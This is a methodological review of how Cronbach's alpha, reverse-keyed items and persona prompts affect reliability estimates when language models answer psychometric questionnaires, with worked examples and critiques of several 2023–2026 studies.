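Alpha falls by almost the same amount in both groups, but the reversed items improve the score in the first and damage it in the second. A researcher can't tell these cases apart from alpha alone and needs a measure from outside the scale, such as a test result or a rating by someone who knows the person. Short reverse-keyed scales predicted the standardised test better than forward-keyed ones did, which favours reversed items, but this is only one comparison.

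Reversed items modestly reduce internal consistency in human data, but an effect that small cannot explain the fall in r̄ from 0.61 to near zero for the models in Meyer and colleagues' panel. Reversed items might harm a model's answers more than a person's, for example because the model misreads them, but there was little sign of that in the negation check described earlier. Dropping the reversed items would restore a high alpha without making the scores any more meaningful.

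### The same alpha from forgotten recoding

A negative alpha can also simply mean that someone forgot to recode the reverse-keyed items. With recoding, the trait has the same sign in every item and the bias has opposite signs in the two kinds of item. Without it, the bias has the same sign in every item and the trait has opposite signs, so Var(T) and Var(b) swap positions in the general expression.

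If ideal respondents, who have no response bias, answer ten items with a trait variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, correct scoring gives an alpha of 0.91 regardless of which items are reverse-keyed. If the researcher forgets to recode the reverse-keyed items, alpha is 0.63 with two of them and −1.11 with five, the same values as for the respondents who differed only in bias.

| Five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items | Differ only in the trait | Differ only in bias |
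|---|---|---|
| Alpha with recoding | 0.91 | −1.11 |
| Alpha without recoding | −1.11 | 0.91 |
| Correlation between raw means F and R | −0.83 | +0.83 |

The table also shows how an attempt to fix the problem can go wrong. A researcher who gets an alpha of −1.11 from a panel of biased models may suspect a scoring error and remove the recoding, which raises alpha to 0.91. The scale then measures only bias, although the higher alpha seems to confirm that the error is gone. Software that automatically flips any item correlating negatively with the rest would have the same effect.

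The sign of the correlation between F and R, in the last row of the table, distinguishes the two cases, but only if the answers are raw. Some data files store reverse-keyed answers after recoding, which changes the sign of the correlation and makes respondents who follow the content look like respondents who agree with everything. Checking the average answer to an item on which most people clearly lean one way can reveal this. If most employees in a sample appear to agree that they resist new ideas, the answers to that item have probably already been recoded.

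### An audit that mixed two codings

In August 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 37 language models with 263 Lithuanian employees in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using the same survey and employee profiles as in their October study of decision models. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers resembled the human data. The score combined the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, alpha, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between demographic groups.

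The 13 reverse-keyed items were already recoded in the file of human answers but still raw in the file of model answers, and the analysis compared the two directly. GPT-5.4-mini and the employees gave nearly the same raw answers to "I usually resist new ideas", but the stored averages were 4.14 for the employees and 1.97 for the model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reported the error in an appendix to the October paper and recalculated the results.

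In a robustness check in the August paper, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether the models were consistent on the reverse-keyed items. The result was negative for all 37 models. They correctly took this as a sign that the models were following the content, but it was also a sign that the models' answers still needed recoding.

#### Alpha and omega

The researchers calculated the reliability part of the score as 1 minus the difference between a model's alpha and the human alpha on an 18-item scale of attitudes to change. Five of the 18 items are reverse-keyed, and the human alpha was 0.92. If all items correlate equally, leaving those five unrecoded lowers an alpha of 0.92 to about 0.53. A model that imitated the employees perfectly would therefore have scored about 0.61 on reliability instead of 1.

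Grok 4.20 scored only 0.06, which implies an alpha of about zero. The August paper attributed its low score and Llama 4 Maverick's to degenerate answers. The October paper instead says that the unrecoded items had moved some models' alphas far from the human value. After the correction, the reliability score rose for all 36 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescored, with a median gain of 0.11.

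Hierarchical omega changed even more. This coefficient estimates how much of the variance in total scores comes from one general factor in a fitted factor model. In the first version, the models' average omega was about 0.93 below the human value on a 15-item scale of engagement with change, which has eight reverse-keyed items, and 0.22 below it on the attitude scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė interpreted this as models merging several distinct attitudes into one. In the revised version, the average is within 0.02 of the human value on both scales. These gaps had appeared only on the two scales with unrecoded items, so they almost certainly came from the missing recoding, which a more advanced reliability coefficient does not correct for.

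The first version also reported that models reproduced reverse-keyed items much better than forward-keyed ones, and attributed this to reversed items disrupting the models' tendency to agree. The revised analysis measures the mismatch differently and finds that models reproduce reverse-keyed items slightly worse.

The August paper also attributes models' inflated alphas partly to their use of a narrow range of the answer scale. This claim is doubtful for a reason unrelated to recoding. If every respondent's answers move halfway towards the midpoint, the item variances and the variance of the totals all shrink to a quarter of their original size, and alpha stays the same. A narrow range goes with a higher alpha only if the noise shrinks more than the differences that the items share.

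#### Rankings

The correction raised every model's score, by a median of 0.093, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.79. GPT-5.4-mini had ranked first out of 37 models with an overall score of 0.714. Its score rose to 0.743, but it fell to tenth out of 36 because other models gained more. MiniMax M3 ranked first after the correction, with 0.813. The new ranking excludes one model that had completed too few questionnaires.

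The component measuring the match with human correlations between items rose for every model, by a median of 0.37, but the component measuring the match with the indirect effect fell for 30 of the 36, by a median of 0.18. Some of the earlier agreement on the indirect effect had therefore depended on scores that wrongly combined recoded and unrecoded items. Rankings shifted mainly because the changes in reliability and in the indirect effect varied so much between models.

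#### An acquiescence index that measured something else

The August paper reported that almost all models agreed more than people did, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations and by 1.29 for GPT-5.4-mini. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, these figures are based on an index that subtracts the mean of the reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed items. When calculated from raw answers, this index is the keying gap, F − R, which is 0 for a respondent who agrees with everything.

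Because of the mixed coding, the formula measured different things in people and models. The human answers were already recoded, so on a five-point scale the formula gave F − (6 − R), or F + R − 6, which measures agree bias. For models it gave F − R, the keying gap, which measures how well they followed the content. The audit therefore subtracted people's agree bias from the models' keying gap. If a person and a model both answer with F = 4.5 and R = 1.5, the person gets 0 and the model gets 3, so the model looks far more acquiescent even though their answers are identical.

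In the October paper, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė renamed the old index the keying gap and measured acquiescence by averaging the raw means of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. On this measure, GPT-5.4-mini agrees only 0.21 standard deviations more than people do. Its keying gap is also smaller, at 1.51 compared with 2.00 for people. The models gave more answers at the midpoint and fewer at the ends of the scale, and their answers differed less between the two kinds of item. This pattern replaced the earlier interpretation that the models were prone to agree.

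Correcting the coding did not change the audit's main conclusion that no language model clearly beats a Gaussian copula, a purely statistical method that generates artificial respondents from the distributions and correlations in real data. A separate error had left one component out of the copula's score. With both errors fixed, the copula scores 0.927 when it is fitted to the same people it is compared with and 0.824 when it is fitted only to others. Correct coding also made some results worse for the models. A regression trained on GPT-5.4-mini's answers had already predicted real employees' work performance worse than guessing the average, with an R² of −0.62, and the correction lowered the R² to −1.79.

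## What alpha means for repeated runs, personas and different models

Cronbach's alpha depends on differences between respondents, so it can't be a property of a single language model. To report an alpha for GPT-4, a researcher has to choose what counts as a respondent, and the meaning of the alpha depends on that choice. The same model and items can give an undefined alpha across repeated runs and an alpha above 0.9 across personas.

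| Respondent unit | Source of the differences | What a high alpha indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, fresh contexts | Random choice of tokens | A fluke or an error, since alpha should be near 0 |
| Repeated runs, shared context | Early answers that influence later ones | The model stays in line with its own transcript |
| Personas on one model | Descriptions in the prompt | The model applies each description uniformly |
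| Different models | Training | The models differ consistently in a trait, a response bias or something else |

### Repeated runs of one model

If a model gives the same answers in every run, the item scores and total scores all have a variance of 0. Alpha is then undefined because calculating it involves dividing 0 by 0.

Sühr and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use factor analysis to check whether the 60 items of the BFI-2 group into five traits. Factor analysis explains the correlations between items by a few unobserved variables, called factors. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Calculating a correlation requires dividing by each item's standard deviation, so if an item never varies, its correlation with any other item is undefined. Without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered most items the same way every time, even at temperatures of 0.5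 and 1, so the data lacked the correlations that factor analysis needs.

Other models' answers do vary between runs. Contreras asked each model every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, and no model gave 30 identical answers to any item. But this variation doesn't make alpha across runs meaningful, because each item had a fresh context. Nothing links a model's seventh answer to one item with its seventh answer to another, so the runs could be reordered separately for each item without losing information. Across such runs, items correlate only by chance, and alpha should be about 0. With 12 items and 30 runs, the estimate would typically fall between about −0.8 and 0.4. Contreras therefore averaged each model's answers over its runs and calculated alpha across models.

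When a model answers all the items in a shared context, a random early answer can influence all the later ones. Sühr and colleagues used this to create variation in one condition. They fixed the answer to the first BFI-2 item at one of the five options, then asked the other 59 with all earlier answers visible. Across 100 questionnaires per model, alpha averaged 0.65 for GPT-4, 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.96 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people on the same inventory. Llama 2's alpha was higher than the human figure even though the prompts described no person and the questionnaires had only five different beginnings. Its alpha most likely shows how strongly the model's earlier answers influence its later ones.

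Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how reproducible a persona's answers are. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the same 30 personas 20 times on each of 31 models. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that lies between personas rather than between repeats, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87. For 23 models, it was at least 0.78, a published value for people. Most models therefore play a given persona about as steadily as a person answers on two occasions. This doesn't show that a real person with the same profile would answer the same way.

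### Personas as respondents

With persona prompts, the researcher supplies the differences between personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė showed the effect of these differences by changing only one field of a profile. Switching between manager and non-manager moved scale scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with 0.33 for level of education and only 0.06 for gender. Alpha across personas measures how uniformly a model applies this information to all the items of a scale.

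A very simple program could get an alpha of exactly 1. Suppose it looks for the word "outgoing" or "shy" in the persona. For an outgoing persona it answers 4 to every forward-keyed extraversion item and 2 to every reverse-keyed one, and for a shy persona it does the opposite. After recoding, each persona has the same score on every item, which makes alpha 1. People get lower values partly because their answers are less uniform. For example, an outgoing person may love parties and hate speaking in public.

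Alpha across personas also can't detect a response bias that all personas share. If a model answers one point closer to agreement whichever persona it plays, this adds the same constant to every persona's answers and doesn't change any variance. Alpha and the forward-reverse correlation are then the same as for an unbiased model, unless answers hit the ends of the scale.

This explains why two studies found opposite correlations between forward- and reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues compared different models without personas and found positive correlations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared personas within each model and found a negative correlation in all 31 models they checked. Models differ a lot in their response bias, whereas personas on one model differ mainly in what the prompt says about them. A negative correlation across personas is good evidence that the model follows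 the content of the items, but the model may still be heavily biased.

### The case for reliable measurement

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for treating these scores as reliable. The collaboration, led by Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, gave the IPIP-NEO-300 and the BFI to models including Google's PaLM family, and used short fictional personas to create variation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The research covered 18 models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

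According to Contreras's summary, the study administered questionnaire items more than half a million times and found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 between the models' trait scores and established human benchmarks. That range applies only to the largest instruction-tuned models. Persona prompts also shifted the text the models wrote in the expected direction.

Sühr and colleagues describe their reliability coefficients as considerably lower than PaLM's, although their alphas with personas averaged between 0.70 and 0.94. Response bias alone can't explain coefficients as high as PaLM's, because it largely cancels out on the nearly balanced 60-item scales of the IPIP-NEO-300. Even without noise, respondents who differed only in bias would get an alpha of at most 0.59 on these scales, so a higher alpha requires answers that follow the content of the items.

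The gap between the two studies is less impressive than it looks, because the BFI-2 has only 12 items per trait. Making a scale five times as long with equally good items raises alpha from 0.70 to 0.92, or from 0.90 to 0.98. Sühr and colleagues mention test length as one possible explanation. Another is that PaLM was better at simulating a range of personalities.

Agreement between questionnaires is also easier to achieve with personas than with people, because a model that infers from a description that someone is outgoing can apply that inference to both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. The changes in written text are stronger evidence because they go beyond rating scales. They show that a prompt can control how a model presents itself, which is useful for designing chatbots, but not that the model has a trait of its own without the persona.

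### High alpha with a poor factor model

Sühr and colleagues used 100 personas of the same kind that Serapio-García and colleagues used. One described a vegan who practises yoga daily, meditates and works in marketing. A description like this doesn't mention most of the traits in the BFI-2, so the model has to infer them.

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a factor model reproduces the data than a model in which all items are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.95. Each cell below gives the average CFI over the five traits, first for shared contexts and then for fresh contexts.

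| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
| GPT-4 personas | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

All the alphas reach the usual minimum of 0.7, but none of the factor models fits the personas' answers. Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit to a single factor. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha can't be interpreted as reliability when the factor model it assumes doesn't fit.

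By that standard the human alpha is doubtful too, because one factor fits people's answers (0.79) hardly better than GPT-4's (0.78). The human and persona results differ more clearly when the factor model is more detailed. With three facets per trait, the human fit rises to 0.90, and adding a factor for acquiescence makes it acceptable or nearly so. For the personas, adding facets mostly worsens the fit, and the software found no solution for any language model once the acquiescence factor was included.

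Fit dropped with facets partly because Sühr and colleagues required the three facets of a trait to be uncorrelated. If facets can correlate freely, a three-facet model includes the one-factor model as a special case, so its fit couldn't fall from 0.78 to 0.55. The drop therefore suggests that GPT-4's facets were strongly correlated, not that its answers had no structure. People's facets also correlate, so the human value of 0.90 is very unlikely to come from a model with the same restriction. A sample of 100 also tends to lower the fit of a model with all 60 items, even when the model is correct.

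Sühr and colleagues also ran an analysis that doesn't depend on that restriction, extracting five principal components from each set of answers. In people, these components closely match the five traits. None of the language models produced this pattern. The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items of a trait should also load in opposite directions, but only GPT-4 showed some sign of this.

That last result makes Llama 2's alpha of 0.94 hard to explain. Each BFI-2 trait has six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items. After recoding, an alpha that high is possible only if the raw answers to the two kinds of item are clearly negatively correlated. Since Llama 2 showed no such separation, its alpha may have been calculated from raw answers or after flipping items to fit the data. In either case, agreement with both kinds of item could have produced the high alpha.

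Sühr and colleagues calculated hierarchical omega from single-factor models, so it can't separate a general factor from narrower ones. It was within 0.02 of alpha for every language model. In a German sample of people, omega was 0.79 and alpha was 0.87.

### Human-like alphas from unlike answers

#### Half the variance and the same alpha

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used a much larger human sample for comparison: the answers of 6,245 adults to 14 questions about digital skills from a Korean national survey. Seven questions concern computers and seven concern mobile devices, each with four options from "not at all" to "very much". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered the same questions as 1,300 personas that matched the population in age, education, region and sex.

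| | Computer, people | Computer, personas | Mobile, people | Mobile, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Answers using the lowest option | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Respondents choosing it for every item | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

Alpha was nearly the same for the personas as for humans, even though the personas lacked the least skilled part of the population. The item variances and the variance of the total scores had shrunk by similar proportions, and alpha depends on the ratio between them. On the computer scale, the personas had 45% of the human item variance and 41% of the human variance in total scores. This raised the ratio only from about 0.17 to 0.19, which lowered alpha by 0.02. On the mobile scale, both variances were 51% of the human values, so alpha stayed the same.

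The personas differed less in skill than people do, which should have lowered alpha. Song and Hong estimate from simulations that alpha would have fallen by about 0.055 if the personas' answers had been as noisy as people's, but they were less noisy. Song and Hong used a Rasch model, which predicts an answer from a person's skill and an item's difficulty, and fixed the item difficulties at the human values. On 12 of the 14 items, the personas' answers were clearly more predictable than they would be under this model. The lower noise offset most of the drop in alpha that the smaller differences in skill would have caused.

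More informative personas helped only a little. When Song and Hong added facts about people's access to devices and use of them, the lowest option still made up only about 1.3% of answers. When a persona stated that the person had not used the internet in the past month, the model usually gave a low answer but not the lowest. It chose the lowest option for 17% of the computer items and the second-lowest for 75%, whereas people who reported the same chose the lowest for 78%.

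A developer who tested a new questionnaire on personas before giving it to people would probably merge the lowest option with the next one, because the personas almost never chose it. The same merge in the human data would put about a quarter of people at the bottom of the computer scale. All 14 items also ask what people can do, so a readiness to claim skills could raise alpha for both personas and people.

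#### How many facts the prompt contains

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, show how much alpha depends on the information in the prompt. They repeated a 2005 study of retirement saving, in which 270 working Americans answered four short scales, but had the language model Qwen3 14B answer as real participants of an American social survey. One version of the prompt gave three facts about the person (age, gender and country), another gave seven, and a third added the person's answers to an average of 465 survey questions.

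| Scale | People, 2005 | Three facts | Seven facts | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future time perspective | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge of retirement planning | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Financial risk tolerance | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Retirement saving | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

When the prompt gave only each persona's nationality, age and gender, the personas barely differed. All were American, so only age and gender distinguished them, and their scores for future time perspective had a standard deviation of 0.16 on a seven-point scale. Adding four more facts to each persona raised alpha for future time perspective from 0.24 to 0.71, with the same model and items.

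Judged by alpha, personas built from seven facts imitated people best, better than those built from hundreds of survey answers, but they were also more stereotyped. On future time perspective, 267 seven-fact personas produced 151 different sets of answers, and the ten most common sets accounted for 32% of the personas. With survey answers, 270 personas produced 244 different sets, and the ten most common accounted for 9%.

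Garzón and colleagues attribute the seven-fact personas' alphas to items that move together over a narrow range. The items did correlate more strongly with seven facts than with survey answers. The average correlation between items was 0.25 versus 0.15 for future time perspective, and 0.48 versus 0.29 for risk tolerance. The narrow range is a less convincing explanation, because the item variances for risk tolerance were slightly larger with seven facts, and a narrower range doesn't raise alpha by itself.

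The lower alphas also don't prove that the personas were realistic. Garzón and colleagues didn't have the individual answers from 2005, so they couldn't check which personas varied as much as people did. An alpha of 0.55 is further from the human 0.75 than 0.71 is. Adding survey answers reproduced the original study's three-way interaction between knowledge, time perspective and risk tolerance at about half its size, but it also produced one interaction that people had not shown and reversed the sign of another.

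Of the four scales, only future time perspective has reverse-keyed items (four of its six). It also has the lowest alpha in people and in both better-informed groups of personas. Response bias may therefore be raising alpha on the other three scales. But the keying may not be the only reason for future time perspective's low alpha, because that scale is also broader than the others, with items ranging from saving for a rainy day to living for the moment.

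#### Subscales that run together

In the Lithuanian audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, models had higher alphas than the employees they imitated in 79% of model-subscale combinations, with a median difference of 0.05. But a single persona's answers varied much less from item to item than a single employee's (standard deviation 0.79 versus 1.19).

The models' answers also distinguished less clearly between subscales than the employees' did. For each pair of subscales, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė divided the typical correlation between items from different subscales by the typical correlation within them. A ratio above 0.85 suggests that two subscales are hard to tell apart. The ratio exceeded 0.85 for 33% of the pairs in the employees' answers and for an average of 67% in the models'. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may, for instance, infer that someone is a good employee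 and rate their energy, dedication and absorption in work equally high, which would raise the alpha of every subscale while making the distinctions between them meaningless.

Some of the structure remained. On the work performance questionnaire, the loadings matched the human ones better than chance for all 30 models with a usable factor solution. On the attitudes to change questionnaire, only 16 of 37 models passed the same test. A simple classifier could still distinguish each model's answers from the employees'. Given one questionnaire completed by a model and one by an employee, it would typically identify the model's 99% of the time.

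### Different models as respondents

A dataset can also contain several models that each play many personas. Alpha can't detect a model's bias within that model's data, but differences in bias between models add to the variance of the pooled data. Suppose personas differ in a trait with a variance of 0.5, noise has a variance of 1, and a scale has ten items. Within one model, alpha is 0.83 whatever the key. If the researcher pools many models whose biases also have a variance of 0.5, alpha rises to 0.91 with forward-keyed items only and falls to 0.74 with a balanced key, even though no persona's answers have changed.

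Without personas, only the differences between models remain. The 3% figure from Zierahn and colleagues suggests that these differences are small on Big Five inventories. Before testing their 244 models, they checked whether the items of five such inventories make sense for language models. The original human items failed this check, but adapted versions could pass it.

The models also didn't show five separate traits. Four of the five correlated at 0.92 or more, so each shared at least 85% of its variance with each of the others. A scale for any one of the four could have a high alpha without measuring anything specific to that trait, and a scale that mixed items from all four could also have a high alpha. Alignment training is one likely reason for these correlations. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the results suggest that this training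 moves scores towards the socially desirable end. A general tendency to agree could also contribute if the scales have more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items.

The questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language models looks far better by the usual standards. Across 25 models, its five scales have alphas between 0.93 and 0.97, which means an average correlation between items of roughly 0.45 to 0.6. The table compares these alphas with the correlation between each model's self-description and 151 people's ratings of its actual replies.

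| Scale | Items | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.972 | 0.18 |
| Deference | 26 | 0.974 | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.936 | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.940 | 0.40 |

High alphas are compatible with the finding that models differ little. Alpha compares differences between respondents with noise. Averaging over many runs makes small differences measurable by removing most of the noise, but it doesn't make them larger or more important. Suppose 3% of the variance in single answers lies between models and the rest is random variation between runs. A 29-item scale would then have an alpha of 0.47 with one run per model and 0.96 with averages over 30 runs. The 3% that Zierahn and colleagues report refers to scores, and the remaining variance need not be random, so this example is only an illustration.

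Using the same 25 models to choose the items probably raised the alphas too. With so few models, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.2, so a large pool of items will contain many that correlate by chance. Contreras selected the items using the first 15 runs and found almost the same alphas in the other 15, but the models' answers are stable across runs, so a chance similarity between models would appear in both halves. The factor model also fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.65 at best, although the factors were very similar in the two halves.

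Unreliable ratings can't fully explain the weak link with behaviour. On guardedness, the human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the observed value was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the strongest correlation with human ratings, but self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. With 25 models, each of these correlations is imprecise, and the interval for verbosity's correlation with human ratings runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average across the five traits is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18.

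Contreras also wrote scenario items about the same behaviours, in which a model chooses one of four actions. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the agree-disagree items, with an average correlation of −0.07. Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar mismatch with questionnaires designed for people. Scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match how models behaved in realistic tasks, and some of the correlations were negative.

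## What reliability statistics assume about how answers are produced

Researchers often treat a human-like alpha as evidence that a questionnaire works on language models. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-false questionnaire that clinicians use. Most models had alphas around 0.8, close to published human values, and the study treats this as evidence for the test's validity for models. *From Five Dimensions to Many* compared model-generated answers with human ones on 18 psychological constructs. The models had the higher alpha on 16 of them, averaging 0.87 against 0.75 for people. The study attributes this to the absence in models of sources of noise such as inattention and passing moods.

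Both interpretations carry over an assumption from human testing about why answers to different items vary together. The argument against carrying it over has four premises:

1. Alpha shows how reliably a scale measures a trait only if its items vary together because of that trait and their errors are unrelated.
2. For people, a theory of how they answer and decades of validation support this interpretation.
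3. A model's answers can vary together for other reasons, such as similar wording, recognition of the questionnaire, or earlier answers in the same conversation.
4. No comparable evidence yet rules those reasons out.

If all four premises hold, researchers can calculate alpha for models but can't interpret it as they would for people. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Unrelated errors

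Classical test theory, the framework behind alpha, divides a respondent's score into a true score and an error. The true score is the average the respondent would get if they took the test infinitely many times with no memory of earlier attempts. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores.

According to *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, alpha equals reliability if all items measure one thing, measure it equally strongly, and have uncorrelated errors. Real items rarely measure it equally strongly. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, still defend alpha as a lower bound on reliability. If errors are uncorrelated, an alpha of 0.9 means that reliability is between 0.9 and 1. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* adds that the gap between alpha and reliability is usually no more than a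 few hundredths if the items come close to measuring one thing.

Positively correlated errors can break this guarantee, and a shared context can easily produce them. Suppose a model without any trait answers ten items in one conversation. Its first answer is random. Each later answer keeps 80% of the previous answer's distance from the midpoint, with enough fresh noise added to give all items the same variance. The model might carry over the position it took on the trait, for example by continuing to describe itself as a worrier, or it might carry over only the number it chose.

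| What carries over | Key | Alpha | Correlation of total scores between two conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the trait | Any | 0.91 | 0 |
| Number chosen | All items forward-keyed | 0.91 | 0 |
| Number chosen | Forward- and reverse-keyed items alternate | −6.05 | 0 |

The total score from one conversation does not predict the total from the next, so test-retest reliability is zero in every row, but alpha is still 0.91 in the first two. A balanced key makes it possible to detect the model that repeats numbers, but not the one that stays in character.

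*CAPE* found signs of such carry-over. It gave personality items to models that could see their earlier answers, with the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept much the same profile in all three orders, as people do. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Grouping puts related items next to each other, where one answer can most easily influence the next.

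Whether errors are correlated also depends on what one counts as error. *Rejoinder*, a later contribution to the same debate about alpha, cites a proof that some definition of the true score always makes the errors uncorrelated. Classical test theory alone therefore gives no way to test the assumption that errors are uncorrelated. If one counted the drift within a conversation in the example as part of the true score, alpha would again be a lower bound, but on how reliably the total describes that conversation. Someone who wants to describe the model has to count the drift as error.

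The repetitions in the definition of a true score are hypothetical for people, because nobody can erase a person's memory between two questions. With a model, a researcher can carry them out by starting a new conversation each time. This makes the random part of the answers independent, but two similar statements may still trigger the same quirk in a model. When researchers compare models, such quirks produce correlations between items just as a trait would.

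### Alpha as generalisation over items

The first premise is too strong if one accepts Cronbach's own interpretation of alpha. As *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* recounts, Cronbach took alpha to estimate how strongly two tests would correlate if both were drawn at random from a pool of similar items, and he later rejected the textbook description of it as a lower bound on reliability. His interpretation does not depend on why the items vary together. If a trait, a response bias or a habit of copying makes each model score similarly on two sets of items, alpha correctly predicts that the sets will agree.

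This is a legitimate use of alpha for models if the pool of items suits what is being measured. A pool for measuring neuroticism needs both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The high alphas that Meyer and colleagues found on forward-keyed instruments may well predict how models would score on more forward-keyed items, but they don't extend to reverse-keyed items, where the ranking of the models tended to reverse.

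Test makers often keep the items that raise alpha instead of drawing items at random, so even the narrower generalisation can be too optimistic. The premise therefore holds only for claims about traits.

### How people arrive at an answer

In the standard theory of survey answering, which Roger Tourangeau set out in the 1980s, a respondent works out what the statement means, recalls relevant experiences, forms a judgement from them, and chooses the option that fits. Someone who reads "I worry about things" might remember lying awake before a deadline, decide that this is typical, and choose 4. On this account, answers to different worry items correlate because they draw on the same experiences. Errors such as misreading a word or forgetting an episode mostly affect one item at a time.

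Evidence from outside the questionnaire supports this interpretation. Contreras cites research showing that people's descriptions of themselves agree with how others describe them, especially for easily observed traits. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports a more direct test, using an existing dataset in which 681 people completed short questionnaires about values and personality and rated how closely various replies to everyday questions and dilemmas matched their own thinking. The researchers used four fifths of the people to work out which replies go with which traits, then tested this on the remaining fifth, who identified more with the replies that fitted their questionnaire profiles.

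The theory of how people answer is less well supported. Elek and colleagues point out that researchers rarely observe the four steps. Researchers usually infer a mistake, such as misresponse, when an answer doesn't fit a statistical model that assumes reverse-keyed items mirror forward-keyed ones. With eye tracking, they can see which words people looked at, but not why they chose an option. Several accounts of the answering process can therefore fit the same data.

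*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a factor model fitted to many people describes how they differ from one another. Differences in extraversion may cause differences in people's answers without a single extraversion variable operating inside each person and producing that person's answers. To show that such a variable exists, researchers would have to study individuals over time, but alpha comes from comparing people once. A human sample can therefore have a high alpha even if different people reach their answers in different ways.

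Uher argues that rating-scale responses are judgements about sentences, and that psychologists confuse them with measurements of what the sentences describe (summarised in Yanitski and Westbury, 2026, *semanticfa*). If so, the meanings of the items determine much of the correlation between answers before anyone responds.

These objections weaken the second premise but don't remove the difference between people and models. Psychologists haven't confirmed the mechanism behind human answers, but they have many findings that link those answers to something outside the questionnaire. These findings justify the usual interpretation of alpha better than the four steps do. A fair comparison therefore requires the same kind of outside evidence about models, but not a complete account of how they produce an answer.

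### Similar wording

Statements that mean nearly the same thing tend to get similar answers. In three samples of organisational surveys, Arnulf and colleagues (2014) found that similarity of meaning alone explained 47% to 79% of the variance in how strongly pairs of items correlated. Similarity measured with the same early methods explained almost none of the variance on a personality inventory.

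Yanitski and Westbury repeated this kind of analysis with a modern language model and the 50-item Big Five Markers. The model converts each item into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Without collecting any answers to the questionnaire, they calculated the similarity of every pair of items and ran a factor analysis on these similarities as if they were correlations between answers.

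They then compared the results with the answers of 874,434 people. Pairs of items with more similar wording tended to get more similar answers (r = 0.46), so wording accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how similar the answers were. Five factors emerged from the text alone. Their match with the closest human factor ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness, where 1 means identical loadings. The wording of a questionnaire can therefore contain something like a trait structure before anyone answers it.

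Items with opposite keys were the main exception. People's raw answers to such pairs tend to correlate negatively, but the embeddings don't reflect this. The similarity of opposite-keyed items about the same trait averaged 0.58, compared with 0.57 for items about different traits. In an earlier study with another embedding model, "I am the life of the party" was about as similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) as to "I make friends easily" (0.32).

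Yanitski and Westbury also tried an equivalent of recoding, multiplying the embedding of each reverse-keyed item by −1. This didn't improve the match with people's raw answers, and it worsened the match with recoded ones. Recoding an answer flips its direction but keeps the item's topic, whereas multiplying the whole embedding by −1 also flips the topic and everything that English sentences have in common.

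A language model that answers questionnaires may distinguish opposites much better than an embedding model does. But it also converts sentences into numbers, so a quirk in how it handles one statement could affect its answers to similar ones. If models have different quirks, items with similar wording would then correlate across models even if the scale measured no trait. If this made items with the same key correlate at 0.5 and left opposite-keyed items uncorrelated, a scale with five items of each kind would still have an alpha of 0.74.

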